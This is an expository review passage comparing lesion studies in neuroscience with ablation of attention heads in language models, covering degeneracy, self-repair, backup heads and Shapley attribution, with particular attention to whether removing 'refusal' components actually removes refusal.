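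Lashley's results can also be interpreted without assuming equipotentialism or a single storage site. *Degeneracy and natural selection*, a page of notes to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, suggests that large areas of cortex may seem dispensable because different sets of neurons can do the same job. If so, an animal that performs normally after a lesion may be using different tissue than before, and the removed tissue may have mattered until then.

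The recent case against localization relies more on statistics than on lesions. *The tip of the iceberg* (Noble, Curtiss and colleagues, 2024) argues that the regions shown in a typical brain-imaging paper are only the most visible part of a much wider effect. The usual analysis tests thousands of small volumes of the brain one by one and displays only those that pass a strict threshold. Suppose a task raises activity by 0.3 standard deviations in each of 100 regions, and an experimenter scans 25 people. With a one-sided threshold of p < 0.001, each region has only about a 4% chance of passing. The published map would show around four active regions, although all 100 respond equally, and the next team might then study only those four.

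Ranking attention heads can mislead researchers in the same way if they keep only the top few. Frank's gate in Qwen had a real but tiny effect, while Siu and colleagues had to treat a large share of the blocks to reproduce most of the effect on refusals.

Noble and colleagues organize the dispute around three pairs of opposing claims, each of which has a counterpart in the study of language models:

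| Localizationist claim | Opposing claim | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Specialization: a region serves one kind of function | Neural reuse: a region serves several | Whether a "refusal head" also does other work |
| Localization of function: one system supports the function | Degeneracy: several different systems can support it | Whether other components can take over |
| Intrinsicality: a region's function belongs to the region itself | Contextualism: it depends on the task and on the rest of the network | Whether the head does the same work on other inputs and at other tokens |

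For the first pair, they cite studies and reviews in which the same brain areas are involved in several kinds of mental activity. For the second, they point to people who regain vision or language after losing tissue that had supported it, and to differences in how people's brains perform the same task. For the third, they note that a region's behaviour, and even a single neuron's, varies with the demands of the environment and the state of the surrounding network.

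Kanwisher's work suggests a reply to the evidence for reuse, which is that averaging across people can make a specialized area look general. Brains differ in shape and in the exact position of each functional area, so a group average can blur two neighbouring areas into one that appears to do both jobs. In 2012 Fedorenko, John Duncan and Kanwisher analysed participants individually and found that Broca's area contains a part that responds selectively to language next to a part that responds to many difficult tasks. A group average could easily hide the boundary between them. A strict threshold can cause the opposite error, making a widespread effect look local.

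Researchers also disagree about whether face recognition is localized. In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues showed that the pattern of activity across a wide area of visual cortex revealed which category of object a person was looking at, even when they excluded the areas that responded most to that category. They concluded that the brain represents faces and objects in a distributed way. Defenders of specialized areas answer that being able to read information from a region does not show that the brain uses it. Gupta and Shenk's comparison of attention heads supports the same caution for language models.

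Critics also point to findings that failed to replicate. Ozkirli and colleagues describe a study that linked liberal and conservative views to the volume of particular brain structures. A later team tried to reproduce this and several other links between brain structure and behaviour, and failed for almost all of them. That is good evidence against many published claims of that type. It is much less relevant to the face area, because correlating opinions with anatomy is a far weaker test than repeatedly finding a strong response in individual brains.

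The two camps disagree less than their labels suggest. Noble and colleagues reject equipotentialism and accept that localizing methods have identified areas important for movement and language, and that these methods show some promise for planning surgery. They expect basic and automatic processes, such as early vision, to have more specialized circuits than complex ones. But they also point out that a region may usually take part in a function, perhaps because its structure suits the computation, without being the only tissue that could perform it. A safety measure that removes a component relies on the premise that no other component can substitute for it, so the difference between regular and necessary involvement matters more here than the choice between the two labels.

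### Degeneracy, redundancy and multifunctionality

In a 2001 review, the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally defined degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. The term is neutral here, as in physics, where it already described distinct states of an atom that have the same energy.

The standard example of degeneracy is the genetic code. Cells build proteins from 20 amino acids and specify each one with a codon, a sequence of three chemical letters. There are four possible letters, which give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 codons, so several can specify the same amino acid. As Ozkirli and colleagues explain, UCU, UCC, UCA and UCG all specify serine, so a mutation in the last letter of any of them leaves the protein unchanged.

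Two other properties are easy to confuse with degeneracy. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, separate the three as follows, here with an example for each:

| Property | Structure and function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Identical parts serve the same function | Two identical pumps on one pipe |
| Multifunctionality | One part serves several functions | A neuron in a language model that responds to unrelated topics |
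| Degeneracy | Different parts can serve the same function | Two different chemical pathways that break down glucose |

Some researchers, however, use "redundancy" and "degeneracy" as synonyms, as Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011) warn in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*. When a paper on language models describes two attention heads as redundant, this may mean only that the model still worked when either one was removed.

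The glucose example comes from Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*. The two pathways can substitute for each other, but their overall effects on the cell differ. By Whitacre's definition, degenerate components are interchangeable under some conditions and do distinct things under others. Codons fit this definition too. In 2013 Arvind Subramaniam and colleagues found that codons for the same amino acid, which work about equally well in well-fed bacteria, can yield very different amounts of protein when that amino acid is scarce.

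Conditional overlap can look like duplication in an experiment on a fixed set of inputs. Imagine a model in which one head responds to threats and another to requests for private data, and either can trigger a refusal. A user asks for a threatening letter that demands a neighbour's passwords. If an experimenter removes either head, the other still triggers a refusal, so the two look like spare copies. But if the letter doesn't mention passwords, only the first head responds, and removing it makes the model comply. If the heads were true copies, the remaining one would still trigger a refusal. The experimenter can tell the two cases apart only by testing requests on which the heads might respond differently.

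Degeneracy can also spread a disturbance well beyond the parts that share a function. Whitacre illustrates this with agents that can each do two tasks but only one at a time. Suppose one agent can do A or B, and another can do B or C. If C needs more work, the second agent moves from B to C, and the first moves from A to B. Spare capacity in A then relieves the shortage in C, although neither agent can do both A and C. Identical copies could not form such a chain, because they could help only with their own tasks.

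Edelman and Gally proposed that evolved systems have many components with overlapping functions, whereas planned systems generally do not. Engineers usually give each part a single job and add identical spares, which makes cause and effect easier to follow. A language model falls between the two because people design its architecture, giving all the heads in a layer the same form, but training determines what each head does. Ordinary training does not prevent two heads from learning partly overlapping jobs, so degeneracy seems at least as likely as exact duplication. Only experiments on particular models can show how common it is.

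Two heads that can both produce a refusal are degenerate in Edelman and Gally's sense if their weights differ. Although the heads have the same form, they are not identical structures, as redundancy would require. The relevant structure includes the weights, which determine which tokens a head attends to and what it adds to the residual stream.

### The same rhythm from different networks

The clearest demonstration of degeneracy in a nervous system comes from the pyloric network, a small group of neurons that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (Bernard, 2023) describes how a pacemaker neuron and two neurons electrically coupled to it inhibit two types of follower neuron. The groups fire one after another in a repeating pattern.

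In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified pyloric network. They varied the strength of the connections between cells and the properties of the cells, including how readily different ions cross the membrane. Very different settings produced nearly the same rhythm. Bernard shows two of these model networks with similar voltage traces but very different cells and synapses. Recordings from living animals confirmed that individuals with different underlying properties can share the same rhythm.

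This makes experiments that remove one thing at a time hard to interpret. Bernard imagines a researcher who gives several animals a drug that blocks one electrical current, to test whether that current controls the rhythm. The rhythm weakens in some animals, but the drug may have no effect in others, whose networks rely on different currents. Suppose the rhythm loses 60% of its strength in five animals and nothing in another five. The average loss is 30%, which hides the fact that the current is important in half the animals and unimportant in the rest.

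Bernard expresses the point by replacing $y = f(x)$ with $y = f_i(x)$, where $i$ stands for the individual animal. Averaging over animals makes sense if they all follow the same rule and differ only through measurement error, but it can mislead if each animal follows a different rule.

Bernard notes that when animals with the same rhythm at one temperature are warmed, the rhythm may stay stable in some and fail in others. A test at the original temperature would not have revealed this difference. Tests could similarly miss a difference between two language models that refuse the same requests by different means, or a difference in how one model handles two kinds of request.

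Ozkirli and colleagues distinguish degeneracy between individuals, as when two people use different strategies for the same memory task, from degeneracy within one individual, as when one person can use either strategy. Variation between individuals is the easier problem for language models. Every copy of a released model has the same weights, so a result for one copy holds for all copies under the same conditions. It may not hold for a different model, or for the same model after further training. Variation within one model is harder to deal with, because the component that produces a refusal could change from one request to the next. An attribution score averaged over a dataset would then have the same weakness as Bernard's average over animals.

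In Bernard's account, some genes and proteins are indispensable, including those of the ribosome, which builds the cell's proteins. Degeneracy can be high for one function and absent for another in the same organism.

### A measure of degeneracy

In 1999 Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed a way to put a number on degeneracy. Their measure uses mutual information, which states in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the form that Kocaoglu and Alexander give, the degeneracy of a system $X$ with $n$ units and an output $O$ is

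$$D(X;O) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\big\langle MI^{P}(X_j^{k};O)\big\rangle - \frac{k}{n}\,MI^{P}(X;O)\right]$$

Here $X_j^k$ is one subset of $k$ units, and the angle brackets mean an average over all subsets of that size. The superscript $P$ stands for perturbation. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show whether the units affect the output or the output affects the units. To find the direction, the experimenter injects random noise into the units and measures how much information the output then shares with them. Ablation and patching serve a similar purpose in language models.

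The second term inside the brackets is the information a subset would share with the output if that information were spread evenly and without overlap. Half the units would then account for half the information. The measure adds up how much more information the actual subsets share with the output.

Two systems with two units each show how the formula works:

| | Each unit alone | Both together | Term for $k=1$ | Term for $k=2$ | $D$ |
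|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping units | 1 bit | 1 bit | $1 - \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 0.5$ | $1 - 1 = 0$ | 0.5 |
| Separate units | 1 bit | 2 bits | $1 - \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 0$ | $2 - 2 = 0$ | 0 |

In the first system, the second unit shares no information with the output beyond what the first unit already shares. In the second system, each unit contributes a different bit, so neither could replace the other.

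Albert and colleagues describe another form of the same measure, which splits the system in two in every possible way. With the average over splits written out, it is

$$D(X;O) = \frac12 \sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big\langle MI^{P}(X_j^{k};O) + MI^{P}(X\setminus X_j^{k};O) - MI^{P}(X;O)\Big\rangle$$

where $X\setminus X_j^k$ contains all the units outside the subset. If the two parts together share more with the output when counted separately than the whole system does, some of their information overlaps. For the overlapping pair, each split into single units gives $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, and half of that is again 0.5.

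Neither form of the degeneracy measure depends on what the units are made of. The overlapping pair scores 0.5 whether it consists of two copies or two different mechanisms, so the measure leaves out the structural difference that defines degeneracy. Tononi and colleagues also proposed a measure of redundancy, which adds up the information each unit shares with the output on its own and subtracts the information the whole system shares with it. The overlapping pair scores $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ and the separate pair $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$. For any two units, the degeneracy score is half the redundancy score, so in a system this small the two measures carry the same information, and researchers still have to compare the units' structure separately.

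The score can also fall below zero, as Kocaoglu and Alexander found in some of their simulated networks. They suggest this happens because the measure was developed for systems that don't vary on their own. Such variation can change the score, as it does for a staircase light with a switch at each end. If one switch stays put, the position of the other determines whether the light is on, so each switch shares 1 bit with the light when tested alone. Both together also share 1 bit, and the score is 0.5. But if people flip both switches at random, you can't tell from one switch whether the light is on, even though the wiring is the same. Each switch then shares 0 bits, both together still share 1, and the score is $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$.

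Ozkirli and colleagues give a more extreme version of this problem, an animal with 60 on-or-off neurons that always lifts one limb for a red patch and the other for a green one. If only the combined state of all 60 neurons encodes the colour, a researcher who records 59 of them learns nothing about the colour. There are $2^{60}$ possible states, more than the number of seconds since the Big Bang. Nobody has shown that refusal works like this, and the success of simple probes and of the refusal direction counts against it. But the example shows that even if every component had only a weak effect on its own, the components could still matter.

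Kocaoglu and Alexander tested the measure on random networks of ten on-off units. At first, cutting connections raised the score, contrary to expectation. They attributed this to isolated units, whose constant activity the measure could not distinguish from robustness. When they gave every unit a small chance of switching at random, cutting connections lowered the score. Perturbing about half the units at once contributed most to the score. Disturbing a single unit may not reveal the overlap, since the experimenter has to disturb one of the structures that share the function.

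The full calculation is infeasible for a language model. Albert and colleagues point out that a network of 100 units has about $2^{100}$ possible splits, more than $10^{30}$. Llama-2-7b-chat has 1,024 attention heads, which gives about $10^{308}$ subsets, not counting the MLP neurons. Sampling subsets would reduce the work, but estimating the information that large groups share with the output would still require enormous amounts of data. The measure is more useful as a precise description of what to look for, namely parts that can each do more than an even share of the job.

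When functions overlap in this way, damaging several parts together does more harm than the separate lesions would suggest. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) explains this effect by a many-to-one relation between structure and function. An "or" circuit would show the same effect. Frank's experiment found a similar pattern in Phi-4-mini, where disabling ten heads had a far larger effect than disabling the gate alone. Without separate results for the other nine heads, though, it could also be that one of them matters much more than the gate.

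### Removing a microprocessor's transistors

Brain researchers rarely know the right answer in advance, so they can't easily check their methods. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors found in early home computers. They chose three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours".

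In one experiment they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected some games but not others, and a few of these seemed necessary for only one game. By the usual logic of lesion studies, a researcher might have concluded that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was specialized for that game.

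Jonas and Kording call that conclusion grossly misleading. The transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use. One game happened to need a given operation to start and the other two did not, but a fourth might. The experiment correctly identified what each game depended on, but three games were too few to reveal what the transistor does. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have meant more if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation, so that each lesion tested one function.

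The label "refusal head" could be wrong for the same reason. A head that picks out the object of a verb might be essential for recognizing "Write a threatening letter" as a harmful request. Researchers who tested only refusals would see them fail without this head and might conclude that it has a safety function. Testing whether the model can still summarize a letter or answer a grammar question would expose the mistake, provided that the task also requires picking out the object of a verb. Zhou and colleagues checked for such damage in Llama and found little, so their result is harder to dismiss than the Donkey Kong transistor result. However, standard tests cover only some of what a head might do.

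Which components appear relevant also depends on what counts as failure. A transistor that a game needs only on its second level would count as irrelevant if the game still started without it. Ships scores only the first token of a reply, so it can similarly miss components that matter only for later tokens.

In other respects a processor is a poor analogy for a language model. The games it runs are programs stored outside the chip, and the same circuits run all of them, so there was little reason to expect a circuit for a particular game. Training a language model to refuse changes the model's own weights, and could well produce components that mainly serve refusal. Jonas and Kording say that a large mammalian brain has far more functional specialization than their processor. The failure to find meaningful localization in the chip therefore doesn't imply that there is none elsewhere.

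The two systems also respond differently to damage. Removing a single transistor stopped every game in 44% of cases, whereas removing a single head from BERT or Llama usually had little noticeable effect. The heads may have overlapping functions, or the removed heads may do little on the tested inputs. Removing one head at a time can't distinguish between these explanations.

Language models share the processor's main advantage over the brain. Experimenters can measure and change every part exactly, as Geiger and colleagues point out, and they can also restore the model to its earlier state. If random sampling is off and the rest of the computation is held fixed, the same input will give the same output. A brain lesion usually damages neighbouring tissue and the fibres that pass through it, and the brain may reorganize before anyone tests the patient. Nobody can undo the lesion and repeat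 the test on the same person in the same state. A language model's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so anything that compensates for the missing component must already be in the network.

This makes some of the missing experiments feasible. Llama's heads form 523,776 pairs, which researchers could test on a modest set of prompts with enough computing time. The heads also form more than 178 million groups of three, so researchers would have to leave most groups of three or more untested. They also need to test a wide range of behaviours, however good their access is. Jonas and Kording could see the state of every transistor at every moment, but because they tested only three games, they still got a misleading account of what the parts were for.

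## What removing a component shows, and what can take its place

An engineer who removes a component to eliminate a behaviour assumes that no other part of the model would produce it instead. Researchers who study brain lesions have long had to question that assumption. An animal that behaves normally after losing a region may never have needed it, or other tissue may have taken over its function. If the animal loses a behaviour, the region may have produced that behaviour itself or only kept another region working properly. Researchers need more than one kind of lesion to tell these cases apart.

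### Two routes to an eye movement

Monkeys, like people, shift their gaze in quick jumps called saccades. The frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain can each drive saccades. Bell and Bultitude (2018) explain in *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, that each structure has its own connection to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. Applying an electric current to either one quickly produces a saccade.

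Permanent lesions make the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus look like an "or" circuit, in which either structure is enough to produce eye movements. *Saccade-related activity in the prefrontal cortex* describes experiments by Schiller and colleagues, in which monkeys without a frontal eye field had only temporary trouble with eye movements. Monkeys that lost both structures could no longer make saccades to things they saw, and they recovered little. A researcher who removed only the frontal eye field and tested the monkeys late enough would have missed its role.

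Temporary inactivation has a different effect. In one experiment that Bell and Bultitude review, researchers numbed the superior colliculus with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and then stimulated the frontal eye field. If the two routes were independent, this should have produced saccades as usual. About half the time it produced none, and the rest of the time the eyes landed in unusually variable places. *Dynamic control of eye-head gaze shifts by a spiking neural network model* reports that monkeys made no saccades to visual targets when researchers silenced the colliculus on both sides with a drug. Monkeys with permanent lesions there do regain accurate gaze shifts, though slower ones, probably because the rest of the brain can replace the colliculus once it has had time to reorganize.

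The two structures are not exact copies either. Bollimunta, Bogadhi and Krauzlis (2018), in *Comparing frontal eye field and superior colliculus contributions to covert spatial attention*, trained monkeys to detect a change in motion without looking directly at it. Silencing either structure could impair the monkeys' performance. But impairing attention took only half as much disturbance of the colliculus as of the frontal eye field, as measured by the accompanying change in saccades.

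When one component is removed, another can sometimes take over immediately. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers temporarily silenced the primary auditory cortex and a neighbouring area, the dorsal zone, by cooling them separately and together. Only cooling both at once produced deficits in locating sounds as large as those that earlier studies had attributed to the primary area alone.

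A large deficit after a double lesion doesn't prove that two regions can replace each other. In an experiment that Bell and Bultitude recount, Mortimer Mishkin removed the amygdala, the hippocampus or both from monkeys trained to recognize objects. Removing one caused mild deficits and removing both caused severe ones, as if the two structures overlapped in function. But the surgery also damaged the cortex next to them. Later researchers damaged only that cortex and found a similar loss of memory. When they destroyed the amygdala and hippocampus with a toxin that spared the neighbouring cortex and the passing nerve fibres, the monkeys had no deficit, so the apparent backup was a side effect of the wider damage. Similarly, when many attention heads are ablated at once, the model may fail because of the total disturbance rather than because the last substitute is gone.

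### Instructive and permissive roles

Removing a brain region can also disturb a healthy region that depends on it. Zebra finches use two connected regions, Nif and HVC, to sing. Permanent lesions of Nif leave the song intact in the long run, but temporary silencing disrupts it. Bell and Bultitude describe how Otchy and colleagues explained the discrepancy. While they silenced Nif, activity in HVC became abnormal, and the song had the same faults as after damage to HVC itself. When they destroyed Nif, the same thing happened at first, but within one or two days activity in HVC returned to normal and the song recovered.

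To mark this difference, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, call a region instructive if it supplies information that the task requires, and permissive if it has to be active but supplies no such information. For example, a permissive region's steady input may keep another region at the right sensitivity. In the finch, Nif was permissive.

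Some researchers treat recovery from a permanent lesion as the mark of a permissive region. Slonina and colleagues point out that other circuits could also take over from an instructive one, or that the animal might learn to solve the task with different cues. Quintana and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They trained 13 mice to detect faint visual patterns and used light to silence the primary visual cortex in three stages:

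1. They silenced it briefly, on a third of the trials. The mice did much worse on those trials.
2. They silenced it for whole sessions on six consecutive days. By the first full day, the mice had recovered most of their performance.
3. They returned to brief silencing. The mice failed on those trials again.

The mice seem to rely on the visual cortex whenever it is available and to use something else when it is not. If the cortex had been merely permissive, a region that had adapted to its absence should also have kept working when the cortex was briefly silenced. But the light reduced firing by 76% on average, so the mice may have learned to use the remaining activity.

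### Frozen weights do not heal

A language model's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so the model cannot recover over days as these animals did. Its self-repair resembles how a brain can compensate immediately after a region stops working. The lidocaine experiment is therefore a better guide to ablation than the lesions whose effects faded.

Further training is the closest counterpart to recovery over days. Ablating a component from a frozen model shows little about how the model would behave after more training, because training can change the remaining weights. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes extensive recovery in songbirds whose song broke down for 30 to 90 days after researchers permanently muted many inhibitory neurons. The birds eventually sang almost as before, though some of their brain activity remained abnormal. Similarly,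 a retrained model might regain a behaviour without regaining the mechanism that used to produce it.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, discovered self-repair while working out the GPT-2 circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary. When they disabled the "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name, other heads that normally did not copy it began to do so. They called these "backup name movers". They also found heads that make the model less likely to predict the correct name, and speculated that these help it avoid large errors when it is wrong.

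One possible explanation for self-repair was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backup components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled this out as a general explanation by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output itself adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced and later layers can change in response.

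They expected the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that use its output. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP blocks, which had been lowering the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

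Those two changes have different implications for whether a behaviour survives when a component is removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the second with an early component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that reacts by subtracting $0.7x$, so the pair contributes $0.3x$ in total. When the early component is removed, the later one stops subtracting, and the logit falls by only $0.3x$ instead of $x$. This counts as 70% self-repair, but nothing has replaced the early component, and the pair's whole contribution is gone. A true backup would have preserved the contribution. A high rate of self-repair therefore doesn't show by itself that a behaviour survives the removal of the component that produced it.

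### Self-repair on ordinary text

The earlier studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in Pythia-1B, an open model, on a million tokens of the text it was trained on. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

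They found this compensation in many later heads, and in several model families and sizes, but it was incomplete and very uneven. The rest of the model could compensate almost fully for the loss of a head at one token and hardly at all for the same head at another. Sometimes the model's prediction even improved after the ablation. The neurons responsible also varied. In one small model, they listed the ten neurons that compensated most for a given head at each token, and no neuron was on the list for more than 16% of the tokens. An engineer who wanted to remove a behaviour together with its substitutes therefore could not rely on one short list of neurons.

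Part of the compensation comes from layer normalization rather than from other components. Before a model computes its logits, layer normalization divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10 and the removed head contributed 0.5. If what remains is amplified by 2%, the new logit is $(10 - 0.5) \times 1.02 = 9.69$, so the loss is 0.31 rather than 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this step offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

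They also offer a reason why real substitutes might exist. Each layer may act to reduce the errors that remain in the stream's draft of the answer. If an early head fails to do a task, the signal that the task needs doing is still in the stream, and a later head with the same ability can respond. The GPT-2 backups fit this idea, because they also copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been disabled. They are degenerate rather than redundant, because they share an ability with the name movers but use it under different conditions. The idea doesn't fit every head. For example, heads that find repeated patterns did not seem to have substitutes.

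Rushing and Nanda argue that researchers can still find circuits, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that partial compensation rarely hides them. This is reasonable for finding the components that usually produce a behavior, but less reassuring for someone who has to be sure that no other components can produce it.

### Two heads that cover for each other

A score can miss a substitute completely. Suppose refusal requires a total of at least 2 units written along the refusal direction. Head A writes 3, and head B, in a later layer, writes 3 minus whatever A wrote. In the intact model, B therefore writes 0. The model still refuses if someone removes either head alone, because the other then writes 3. It stops refusing only when both are removed.

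Single ablations score both heads at 0, which suggests that neither matters. Direct contributions give all the credit to A. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, splits the credit between them. It is the increase a component brings when components are added to an empty model one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. If A is added first, it brings 3 and B adds nothing. If B is added first, it brings 3, and adding A leaves the total unchanged because A writes 3 but B drops to 0. Each head gets $(3 + 0)/2 = 1.5$.

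| Score | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution in the intact model | 3 | 0 |
| Loss when removed alone | 0 | 0 |
| Loss when removed after the other head | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 |

For $n$ components, the Shapley value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all components and $v(S)$ is how well the system performs when only the components in $S$ are working. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the components in $S$ come before $i$.

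Neuroscientists adopted this idea because of the problems with single lesions. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, concluded that even simple neuronal systems require experiments with several lesions at once. Keinan and colleagues (2004), in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks*, then introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which computes these values from many combinations of lesions. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* compares the method to splitting an office energy bill by how much each person used, so that someone who used nothing pays nothing and interchangeable people pay the same. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies the method to 150 brain areas, and Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does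 What in Deep Learning?*, extend game-theoretic scoring to the units of deep networks.

Shapley values correct the false zeros, but they don't show whether a substitute exists. Consider a different circuit in which A and B each write 1.5 regardless of the other. Their Shapley values are again 1.5 each. Yet removing either head now leaves only 1.5, which is below the threshold, so refusal fails. One needs the interaction between the heads to tell the circuits apart:

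$$I(A,B) = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\})$$

This is $3 - 3 - 3 = -3$ for the heads that compensate for each other and $3 - 1.5 - 1.5 = 0$ for the independent ones. Keinan and colleagues' analysis also quantifies such interactions.

The main obstacle to using Shapley values is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs every subset of components, which is feasible for a dozen but not for the 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7b-chat. Researchers can average over randomly chosen orders instead, but each order takes about 1,024 runs per prompt. A thousand orders would take about a million runs, compared with 1,024 for single ablations. Even with enough computing power, Shapley values for a whole model would mostly describe how heads behave in a broken one. In a random order, half the heads are missing, on average, when a given head's turn comes, and Zhou and colleagues found that Llama produced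 nonsense after they disabled much smaller groups.

### Removing the main heads first

A cheaper method is to remove the components already known to matter and then score the others again. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, do this with the following score:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_{S} - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

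Here $S$ is the set of known components, $u$ is a candidate, $z_M$ is the logits after removing the components in $M$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. The first term is the effect of removing the candidate after the known components have been removed, and the second is the effect of removing it from the intact model. In the two-head example, removing head B has no effect in the intact model but a large effect after head A has been removed. Gong and colleagues prove that no score computed for single components in the intact model can always distinguish a backup like B from a head that does nothing.

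The method was tested on the GPT-2 circuit, where the backups are known. Removing the three name movers reduced the model's preference for the correct name only slightly, from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the effects of removing each group separately.

To compare methods, they measured how often each one ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, where guessing gives 0.5. The growth score reached 0.94, and the best method based on the intact model reached 0.67. To check for the kind of error that misled Mishkin, they also removed other groups of three heads whose loss disturbed the model about as much as losing the name movers did. The score then fell to 0.40, so a general disturbance does not explain the result.

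Subtracting the effect in the intact model matters. A score based only on the damaged model reached 0.76. Sahara, which searches for groups of safety heads, works more like that score. It can find heads that matter together but doesn't distinguish a backup from a head that was already important before the damage.

Outside the GPT-2 circuit, the evidence for the growth score is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with more growth tended to contribute more to repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also has to start from a correct list of the main components.

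### Backups that were active all along

The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. They then changed the signal in these core neurons gradually, on a scale $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ a core neuron has its normal value. At $-1$ it has the value it would take on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. For a later component $r$, the contribution to the correct answer was close to a straight line:

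$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A straight line means that the component responds in proportion to the signal, even in the intact model. If the component switched on only after a loss, the line would stay flat and then rise. Head B in the two-head example also follows the same rule whether or not head A is present.

Of 81 later components that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights, because they worked against the core signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at doses in between fairly well. Layer normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda reported. One likely reason is that removing a head usually shrinks the stream, while giving a neuron its value from the opposite case doesn't necessarily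 do so.

Gong and colleagues describe the GPT-2 backups as dormant, which seems to contradict this account. But their own figures show that the backups contributed 0.57 before the name movers were removed, and Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in that circuit were counterweights. A component can follow a fixed rule and still become important only after another is removed. The two papers therefore differ more in their descriptions than in the facts, and under either description the behaviour can continue after the component is removed.

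The fixed rule might let researchers list likely substitutes before removing anything. Counterweights tended to respond more strongly when their input weights better matched the core neuron's output weights, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. However, the weights did not show whether a component would oppose the core signal or reinforce it, and Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task at a single token.

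### Zeroing and resampling can disagree

On the same scale, zero ablation can overshoot by a wide margin when a component's output is mostly constant. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on true statements and 4 on false ones. The midpoint is 4.5, so $\lambda$ is 1 at an activation of 5 and $-1$ at 4. Setting the neuron to 0 on a true statement then corresponds to $\lambda = -9$, far beyond the $-1$ that a false statement produces.

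*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, on choosing a country's capital from two options. Yavuz picked 12 neurons whose removal had a large estimated or measured effect and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. Zeroing all 12 cut the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Researchers would usually take this as evidence that the 12 neurons are part of the mechanism for recalling capitals.

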